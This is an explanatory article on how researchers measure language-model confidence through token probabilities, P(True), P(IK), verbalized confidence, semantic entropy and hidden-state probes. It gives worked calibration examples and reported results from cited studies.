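# Verbalized confidence and token probabilities as measures of language-model uncertainty

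## The three confidence signals and how they are scored

A large language model answers questions by producing text one small piece at a time, and its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that should express how likely a given answer is to be correct. People can use these scores to decide which answers to check, and software that acts on a model's output can use them to decide when to stop and ask. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence tracks its correctness, that model is much more useful, because its wrong answers tend to have low scores.

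Researchers obtain these scores in three main ways. They can compute token confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. They can have the model judge itself, either by asking it whether a proposed answer is true, which gives a score called P(True), or by training it to predict in advance whether it will answer correctly, which gives P(IK). Or they can ask the model to write its confidence as a number or a phrase, which gives verbalized confidence. The three methods can give quite different scores for the same answer.

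### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text "What is the capital of Australia?", it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in that vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

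Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that has no effect when it equals 1. The token probability p_i is the probability the model assigns to token i, given all the text before it. A decoding program picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the answer is complete.

The decoder can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), or it can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (sampling). Under sampling, a model that puts 0.15 on "Sydney" as its first token will start its answer that way in about 15 runs out of 100. Temperature changes these odds. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with only four candidate tokens, whose logits stay fixed while the temperature varies:

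| Temperature | Logit 2.5 | Logit 1.35 | Logit 1.0 | Logit −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token and a high temperature spreads it out, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. The same model can give the most likely token a probability of 0.869 or 0.453 depending on the temperature, so a token probability means little if the temperature is unknown.

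### Training stages

The probabilities also depend on how developers trained the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of stages. Pretraining produces a base model from an enormous body of data, which for a language model is mostly text. The training loss at this stage is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. On average this loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so pretraining directly rewards accurate probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same kind of loss to example prompts and responses to teach the model to follow instructions.

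Preference fine-tuning comes next and steers the model towards responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human preferences, and then train the language model to earn high rewards from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for tasks, such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what text a model has trained on, describes RLVR as replacing the reward model with a fixed rule that each response passes or fails. Preference fine-tuning and RLVR both judge whole responses, and neither has a term that rewards token probabilities for matching real-world frequencies.

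*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models that went through all of these stages, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by SFT, DPO and RLVR. For the larger model, base training took about 47 days and everything after it took about nine. The developers released the model from the end of each stage, so other researchers can measure a confidence signal before and after each one.

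### One question, three signals

Suppose a model answers the Australia question with "Canberra", which its vocabulary splits into "Can" and "berra", with token probabilities of 0.80 and 0.99. (All figures for this question are invented.) Token confidence combines these probabilities into one score. Multiplying them gives 0.79, the probability of the whole word. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean instead, here 0.89, so that an answer does not score lower just for being long.

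Either way, the score is the probability of a particular wording. Of the 0.20 that did not go to "Can", some may have gone to "Sydney", which is wrong, and some to "The", which could begin the correct answer "The capital is Canberra." Researchers often use the probability of the string "Canberra" to estimate the probability that Canberra is the right answer, but the two are not the same. This problem mostly goes away in multiple-choice questions, because the model only has to produce an option's letter. The probability of that letter is the option's label probability. For free-form answers, researchers can instead sample the model many times and group the answers by meaning. The semantic confidence is the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning as the most common one, so if 17 of 20 samples name Canberra in one wording or another, it is 0.85.

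Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) and P(IK) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study by the AI company Anthropic. To get P(True), they show the model the question and a proposed answer, ask whether that answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and read the probability of the first option. For "Canberra" it might be 0.93. This is also a token probability, but it is for the model's judgment of the answer rather than the answer's wording, so "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" should in principle score alike.

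P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly, made before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model, separate from its token predictions, and trained it on questions for which they had already sampled 30 answers each. If 20 of the 30 were correct, the model was trained on 20 examples marked as known and 10 marked as unknown, so its best prediction for that question was two thirds. For a new question, they read this output at the end of the question. A P(IK) of 0.9 for the Australia question would be the same whether the model then wrote "Canberra" or "Sydney", while P(True) could differ between the two because it concerns a particular answer.

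Researchers measure verbalized confidence by asking the model to state it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted models for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. A model might write "Canberra" and then "0.95". In other versions of the prompt, the researchers asked for the probability in a second turn, or had the model pick a phrase such as "Almost certain", which they converted into a number. The "0.95" is ordinary output text, generated token by token just as "Canberra" was, and its tokens have probabilities of their own. Nothing in this procedure copies the 0.80 or the 0.89 into the written figure, so it takes experiments to find out whether the two kinds of number are related.

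Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that token probabilities are the only one of these signals built into a language model; the model writes a probability only if someone asks for it. However, people who use a model through a chat window see its text but not its token probabilities.

### Calibration and ranking

Scoring a signal requires many questions, with a confidence and a correctness label for each answer. The label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Kim and Kang count an answer as right if, ignoring case and punctuation, it contains an accepted answer or is contained in one. Tian and colleagues had another language model decide whether the answer meant the same as the reference answer.

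A signal is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. This is a property of a whole set of answers, and no single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated. The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

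$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. A lower ECE is better. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each of ten bins, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

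AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving all of them does not change AUROC. Tian and colleagues also report an "AUC", but theirs is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered.

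The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the label, and again lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

It responds to calibration and to the separation of right from wrong answers, both at once. Always answering 0.5 earns exactly 0.25.

An example with ten answers, six of them right, shows how far these measures can diverge. Signal A assigns every answer a confidence of 0.9. Signal B assigns 0.5 to each right answer and 0.1 to each wrong one. Signal C assigns 0.6 to every answer.

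| Signal | Right answers | Wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.154 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

All of A's answers fall into one bin, with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6, so its ECE is 0.30. B's answers fall into two bins. The six right answers have a confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.5, and the four wrong answers have a confidence of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0, a gap of 0.1. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 24 pairs. A has the same confidence in both answers in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. B has higher confidence in the right answer in every pair, so its AUROC is 1.

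A therefore has a slightly better ECE than B, even though B separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly and A does not separate them at all. One signal can be better calibrated than another and still be less useful for ranking answers. C is a clearer example, since a signal can get a perfect ECE just by reporting the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

B has a much better Brier score than A or C. Only 0.09 of A's 0.33 comes from squaring the 0.3 gap between confidence and accuracy. The other 0.24 would remain even without the gap, as C's score shows. B sorts the answers correctly, so its 0.154 comes entirely from wrong confidence values.

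Whether calibration or ranking matters more depends on the use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard ranking as less useful for deployment, because a confidence of 0.9 should be meaningful to the reader. That seems right for a person weighing a single answer. For a system that only has to pass doubtful answers to a human, B is ideal because a cut-off at 0.3 catches all four errors and nothing else, whereas with A the system must pass on every answer or none. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also looked through nine reports and model cards for recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

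Poor calibration is often easy to fix. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in general, uses one number, fitted on a set of labelled answers, to stretch or shrink all the confidences. The formula is the same as for the sampling temperature, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that users set the sampling temperature by hand to vary the text, while the calibration temperature is fitted to data. The paper also shows that the method needs only the probabilities and not the logits, so it works on a written "0.95" as well, and that it never changes which option ranks first. For a plain right-or-wrong confidence, it divides the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by the temperature T. A temperature of about 5.4 turns A's 0.9 into 0.6, which makes A identical to C, with an ECE of zero and an AUROC still at 0.5. B improves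 less because the log-odds of 0.5 are zero, so no temperature can change the confidence of its right answers. Temperature scaling can only push B's wrong answers from 0.1 towards 0, which lowers the ECE from 0.34 to 0.30. Platt scaling, an older method that fits a shift as well as a stretch, can bring B's right answers close to 1 and its wrong answers close to 0. No rescaling can separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives all ten answers the same number.

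## Token probabilities as confidence in an answer

Multiplying the token probabilities of an answer gives its sequence likelihood. For a question x and an answer y of n tokens, it is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If the last token marks the end of the answer, the product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model, sampled at temperature 1, writes exactly this answer and nothing else.

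An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. Programs usually add logarithms instead, because a product of hundreds of probabilities becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. Here the natural logarithms are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.693, which add up to −1.022, and the exponential of that sum is 0.36.

The product shrinks with every token. At 0.9 per token, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a thirty-token answer 0.04, even if both are right. The geometric mean, or length-normalized likelihood, removes this effect by averaging the logarithms before taking the exponential:

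$$P(y \mid x)^{1/n} = \exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

For the three-token answer, −1.022 divided by 3 is −0.341, and the score is about 0.71. This score is the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the score as token confidence when they compared 80 models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*.

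Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret length normalization as assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes roughly true. In their experiments, normalization made a large difference on CoQA, where the questions are about a given passage and the answers vary in length. It made no difference on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are a word or a short phrase.

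### Why neither score is the probability of being right

The sequence likelihood covers a single wording, so a model that always gives the right answer but spreads it evenly over ten wordings scores only 0.1 for each. The geometric mean of the token probabilities, which adjusts for length, is not the probability of any event, and the means for different answers can add up to more than 1. For example, if a model has four equally likely answers of two tokens each, every answer has a likelihood of 0.25 and a geometric mean of 0.5, so the four means add up to 2. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) rescale their scores for this reason in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, and remark that length normalization has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification.

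Both scores also treat all tokens alike. The 0.5 in the example may fall on a choice between "the" and "a", which hardly matters, or on the name that decides whether the answer is right.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including false things, so the wording of a common enough misconception can get a high probability. Features of the prompt unrelated to the truth also affect the probabilities. Lovering et al. (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated*, tested models on prompts that imply how likely each option is, such as a roll of two dice. The identity, order and frequency of the words all affected the probabilities. Regardless of which of two options was more likely, GPT-4o-mini often picked the first and Llama-3.1-8B often picked the second.

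### Multiple-choice questions

When the options are lettered, the answer is a single token, so its probability isn't lowered by the answer's length or split among different wordings. The model still gives some probability to tokens other than the option letters, which researchers can correct for by dividing each letter's probability by the sum for all the option letters.

Normalizing over the option letters discards information. Suppose a model puts 0.30 on "B", 0.10 on the other option letters together and 0.60 on other tokens. The normalized probability of "B" is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. A model that puts 0.75 on "B" and 0.25 on the other option letters also gets 0.75, although the first model would usually have written something else, perhaps an objection to the question. Normalizing also makes the options' probabilities add up to one even when every option is wrong.

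The best-known early results come from Kadavath and colleagues, who in 2022 tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench (a large collection of language-model tests), along with MMLU (which covers academic subjects) and three other question sets. The largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that was hard for them. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. Within BIG-Bench, tasks with higher accuracy did not tend to have better calibration.

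Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. It was worse in BIG-Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters, so the model has to write out the full text of its choice. Kadavath and colleagues did not expect good calibration if the prompt did not list the options, since the probability of a single answer would then be split between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

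They also noticed that a model can do well on multiple-choice questions by weighing the options against each other, without judging whether any of them is right. When they tested this by replacing the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply on MMLU. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and including 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help. The good calibration reported in 2022 therefore came partly from using questions that always had a right answer among the options.

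Those were base models, but most people now use models trained further for chat. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* examined 15 chat models and found that the probability of the top option was consistently miscalibrated. However, in models that were good at the task, wrong answers still tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. The probabilities of more accurate models separated right answers from wrong ones better but were no better calibrated. For these models, the label probability is therefore more trustworthy for ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct than for estimating that likelihood.

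### Paraphrases and semantic confidence

When a model answers in free text, the probability of an answer is split among its different wordings. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "Rome" with 0.2. The most probable string has a probability of only 0.5, but the two strings that mean Paris add up to 0.8. The split can also change which answer ranks first. If "Rome" had a probability of 0.4 and the two Paris strings had 0.3 each, "Rome" would be the most probable string even though Paris had a total of 0.6.

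The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all strings s that share a meaning c:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

The semantic confidence is the largest of these sums, here 0.8. Nobody can list every way of saying "Paris", and Kuhn and colleagues considered the full sum intractable for free-form text. They therefore scored their method by AUROC rather than the Brier score, which needs actual probabilities. However, the share of sampled answers that mean "Paris" estimates the sum, because each sample has a 0.8 probability of meaning "Paris", whatever its wording. With M samples, the standard error of this estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2/M), or about 0.13 for 10 samples and 0.06 for 50.

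Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, an Apple study with over 650 experiments on trivia, factual and mathematical questions, using models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model a question with five solved examples and sampled 50 responses at temperature 1. For short mathematical answers and worked solutions, a program extracted the final answer. For the rest, a second language model reduced each response to a short standard answer and grouped the results. They then compared the semantic confidence with whether the most common answer was right.

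Nearly all base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, for reasons covered later under preference fine-tuning. The base models were not well calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. Their most common answer to the school-level problems in GSM8K was then almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples, so the models were underconfident.

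Semantic confidence describes the most common answer to a question, which may not be the answer a user receives. In the Paris example, one user in five would see "Rome", and the 0.8 does not apply to that response. Tao and colleagues left sampling methods out of their comparison because they wanted to measure the uncertainty of the response the model had actually given, and because producing many answers to every question takes a lot of computation.

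### Semantic entropy

Semantic confidence looks only at the leading answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, uses the whole distribution over meanings:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the probability is on one meaning and grows as the probability spreads out. For the Paris example, with natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.03 over the three strings and 0.50 over the two meanings. Two questions can have the same semantic confidence but different entropies. If the leading answer has probability 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 when one other answer has the remaining 0.4, and 1.23 when four others have 0.1 each. Entropy can rank answers, but it is not a probability of being right and can exceed one, so researchers must convert it to a probability before computing an ECE.

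The calculation involves sampling answers, grouping them by meaning, and computing the entropy over the groups. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model to test whether two answers imply each other, given the question, and grouped those that do. The question is included because "Paris" alone implies little, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris." On 300 answers they labelled by hand, the grouping was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA. A more recent variant, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), drops the implication test and groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

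Grouping can go wrong when it is unclear whether two answers mean the same thing. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although both were right.

Grouping samples by meaning generally helps. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of tasks and open chat models from 2023, such as LLaMA 2 Chat, with ten samples per question. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over the ungrouped strings. A version of semantic entropy that ignores token probabilities and uses the share of samples in each group, as the usual estimate of semantic confidence does, performed about as well. Simply counting the different meanings also helps predict whether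 the model is correct. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 1.89 meanings when the model answered correctly and 3.89 when it did not. This count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On CoQA the gap was wider, with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.77.

The best sampling temperature depends on how the scores will be used. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC at 0.5, but samples drawn at that temperature don't follow the model's own probabilities, and the leading answer tends to make up too large a share of the samples. This does no harm if the scores are only used to rank answers. For calibration, the natural choice is a temperature of 1, which Nakkiran and colleagues used.

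Changing the temperature does not help with an error that the model makes every time. If all the samples repeat the same misconception, semantic confidence is 1 and semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, rather than consistent ones.

### Answers with long reasoning

In mathematical problems, a model typically writes many lines of reasoning and then a short final answer, so a researcher has to decide which tokens' probabilities to use. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compares the options on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of word problems: GSM8K, the harder GSMHard, and SVAMP. The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 under the title *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*.

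Four of the six scores need only a single pass because they reuse the probabilities from the original response. They take the arithmetic or geometric mean of these probabilities, over either the full response or the final answer alone. The other two, P(True) and Monte Carlo dropout, need extra passes through the model. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the model's predictions change. The table shows the ECE of five of the six scores for two of the models.

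| Model and problems | Accuracy | Full response, arithmetic mean | Full response, geometric mean | Final answer, arithmetic mean | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
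| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

The probabilities of the final answer's tokens are a poor indicator of whether the answer is correct. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, the ECE of this score equals the model's error rate on each set (0.042 at an accuracy of 0.958, and 0.190 at 0.810), as happens when confidence is practically 1 for every answer, right or wrong. The model's reasoning has almost completely determined the number by the time it reaches the final answer, so a mistake in the reasoning makes the wrong number just as probable as the right one would have been.

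Averaging token probabilities over the full response works better than scoring only the final answer. The arithmetic mean over all tokens had a lower ECE than both final-answer scores in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, and the geometric mean did in 13. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of the token probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Right and wrong responses started out alike, often with the same stock phrases, but the average then rose in the right responses and fell in the wrong ones. Zhang et al. (2026) also found in *TokUR* that token-level uncertainty correlates strongly with correctness in mathematical reasoning.

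Still, the low ECE on GSM8K looks partly like luck. Llama-3.1-8B's mean token probability over a full response was around 0.8, close to its accuracy on GSM8K and SVAMP. On GSMHard its accuracy fell to 0.35 but its mean token probability barely changed, so the ECE was 0.457. On GSM8K the full-response mean had a Brier score of 0.131, slightly better than the 0.145 that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would get, which suggests that mean token probability helps to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not by much.

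The geometric mean had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean on GSMHard for all five models. A single improbable token lowers the geometric mean more. If the 0.5 in the three-token example drops to 0.05, the arithmetic mean falls from 0.73 to 0.58 and the geometric mean from 0.71 to 0.33. Ma and colleagues conclude that an occasional improbable step is a sign of error. That is plausible, but when every score in a set is far too high, any formula that yields lower scores will reduce the ECE.

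Of the methods with extra passes, dropout did best on the hard problems, with the lowest ECE on GSMHard for every model. Ma and colleagues keep the response fixed, run the model several times with different parts of the network switched off, and compare the probabilities it gives at each token of the final answer. They subtract the average entropy of the single runs from the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The difference is zero if all runs agree, and the confidence is one minus the difference. About five runs are enough for a stable value. The method is very sensitive to the dropout rate, the share of the network switched off. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased the ECE from 0.159 to 0.510 on the examples used for tuning. The researchers chose the rate for each model and problem set with 100 labelled examples, an advantage that the other scores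 in the table did not have.

P(True) normally requires the model to read the question and the whole response again. Ma and colleagues also tried adding the true-or-false question to the end of the original response, which cut the number of tokens to process by 88% on average. The ECE was as good or better in 10 of the 15 combinations. On GSMHard, however, it was much worse for both Llama models, rising from 0.333 to 0.465 for the larger one.

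Labelled examples can also help recalibrate the simple scores. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve from raw confidence to observed accuracy, reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's final-answer score on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064, compared with 0.152 for dropout. As few as 50 labelled examples gave a large improvement. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on GSM8K, however, the recalibrated score had an ECE of 0.019 but a Brier score of 0.059, no better than the 0.058 obtained by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

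The correction also depends on the model and data used to fit it. When Ma and colleagues fitted the curve for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and applied it to GSMHard, the ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.413. When they fitted it on GSMHard and applied it to GSM8K, the ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.355, because a curve fitted to hard problems lowers confidence too much on easy ones. Applying a curve fitted for Qwen3-4B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B on the same GSM8K problems raised the ECE to 0.624.

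## Self-evaluation scores: P(True) and P(IK)

To measure P(True), a researcher first prompts the model with a question and samples an answer, such as "Canberra". A second prompt shows the model the question and that answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability of "A" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "A" and "B". If "A" has a probability of 0.55 and "B" has 0.30, P(True) is 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65.

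P(True) combines features of verbalized confidence and token probabilities. The researcher asks the model a question in words, as with verbalized confidence, but measures the probability of the token "True" in its reply. This probability shows how close the decision was, whereas a written verdict would show only "True" or "False".

### P(True) on a model's own answers

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues first tried the true-or-false question on answers that the model had not produced. They took the correct option and one random wrong option from each multiple-choice question in BIG-Bench. Their largest base model was well calibrated on these, apart from some overconfidence when its score was near 0 or 1.

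They then had models of all four sizes judge their own sampled answers. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic, filling in a missing word at the end of a passage (LAMBADA), mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and writing short Python programs (HumanEval). Judging these answers was harder, because the wrong answers a model samples tend to be ones it assigns high probability, and it has more trouble rejecting those than a random wrong option. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

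With only a generic prompt, most P(True) scores were close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. The largest model still tended to score right answers higher than wrong ones, but on arithmetic it scored almost every answer above 0.5. Adding 20 examples from the same task to the prompt made the scores reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved AUROC much less, so they mainly corrected the level of the scores and changed their order little.

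Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped. In the paper's example, the model is asked who the third US president was, and its samples name Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each. It must then judge whether "James Monroe" is correct. The list shows which answers recur, which is the same kind of information that semantic confidence uses. Scores improved considerably on the short-answer tasks but less on GSM8K and HumanEval. One likely reason is that long answers rarely repeat. In a separate test, Kadavath and colleagues noticed that larger models often wrote many different correct programs for the same problem, so variety among samples was a poor sign of error.

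Combining 20 examples with five samples gave the best Brier score on every task. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that, as models get larger, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them.

They expected some of their methods to work less well after fine-tuning such as RLHF, and later results for chat models are mixed. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had models answer MMLU questions in free text, then asked them whether the response was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.861 and an ECE of 0.074. Phi-3-mini was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.042, but its AUROC was only 0.643. Llama-3-70B did worst on both measures, with an AUROC of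 0.584 and an ECE of 0.200. That ECE is close to the model's error rate of about 0.22, as would happen if nearly every answer got a score close to 1. Direct comparisons in 2026 also found scores concentrated near 1 in post-trained models.

### How a model learns to predict P(IK)

P(IK) is estimated from the question alone, without a proposed answer. To estimate it, Kadavath and colleagues added a value head, a small layer that turns the model's internal state at a given token into a single number. They fine-tuned the whole model along with this head, using the head's output at the last token of the question. Each question had 30 sampled answers, and each answer contributed one label, "known" or "unknown".

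The 30 labels for a question usually contradict each other, but together they tell the model what to predict. If a share q of the sampled answers was right, the average loss for a prediction p is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at p = q, so the best prediction is the share of right answers.

The target for P(IK) is a success rate, which is not always the same as knowledge. The researcher Owain Evans gave Kadavath and colleagues the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. Around three quarters of the numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picks a number at random would have a P(IK) of about 0.75.

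Kadavath and colleagues also tried a version without the value head. They trained the model to state in text how confidently it could answer a question, with a figure such as 0%, 10% or 20%. They hoped that examples in the prompt would help this version on new kinds of task. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they dropped it, though they thought the idea deserved another try. The value head also had the advantage of giving a score at any token in a text.

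### P(IK) on new kinds of questions

Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and writing Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K. For the scores below, a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
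|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

P(IK) was very well calibrated on TriviaQA. The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was worse because most of its scores on new tasks were too low. The problem was most extreme on LAMBADA, where P(IK) was low for practically every passage and the Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. Training on all four tasks solved this problem. On GSM8K, the broader training raised the AUROC but turned underconfidence into overconfidence. The Brier scores for GSM8K look better than they should because the model failed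 most of the problems, so a low score for every problem would do well.

Background material in the prompt also affected P(IK), although the training questions had included none. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. Across TriviaQA, short articles raised P(IK) more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

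Hints had a similar effect on GSM8K problems. P(IK) tended to rise as the prompt included more of a correct solution. Hints copied from a different problem lowered it. Partial solutions that led to a wrong answer raised it, though less than correct ones did, so a high P(IK) can result from misleading text in the prompt.

### Probes on hidden states

Most later researchers leave the language model unchanged and train a separate classifier, called a probe, on its hidden states. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Training a probe takes much less compute than fine-tuning the model, and applying it takes less than generating a single token.

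Later papers use the name P(IK) for different things. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses it for a small classifier that takes the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), P(IK) is the share of 20 sampled answers that are correct, the quantity Kadavath and colleagues trained their model to predict.

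Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest possible probes. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the questions that a model answered correctly, did the same for the questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction w. The score of a new question with hidden state h is its position along that direction:

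$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

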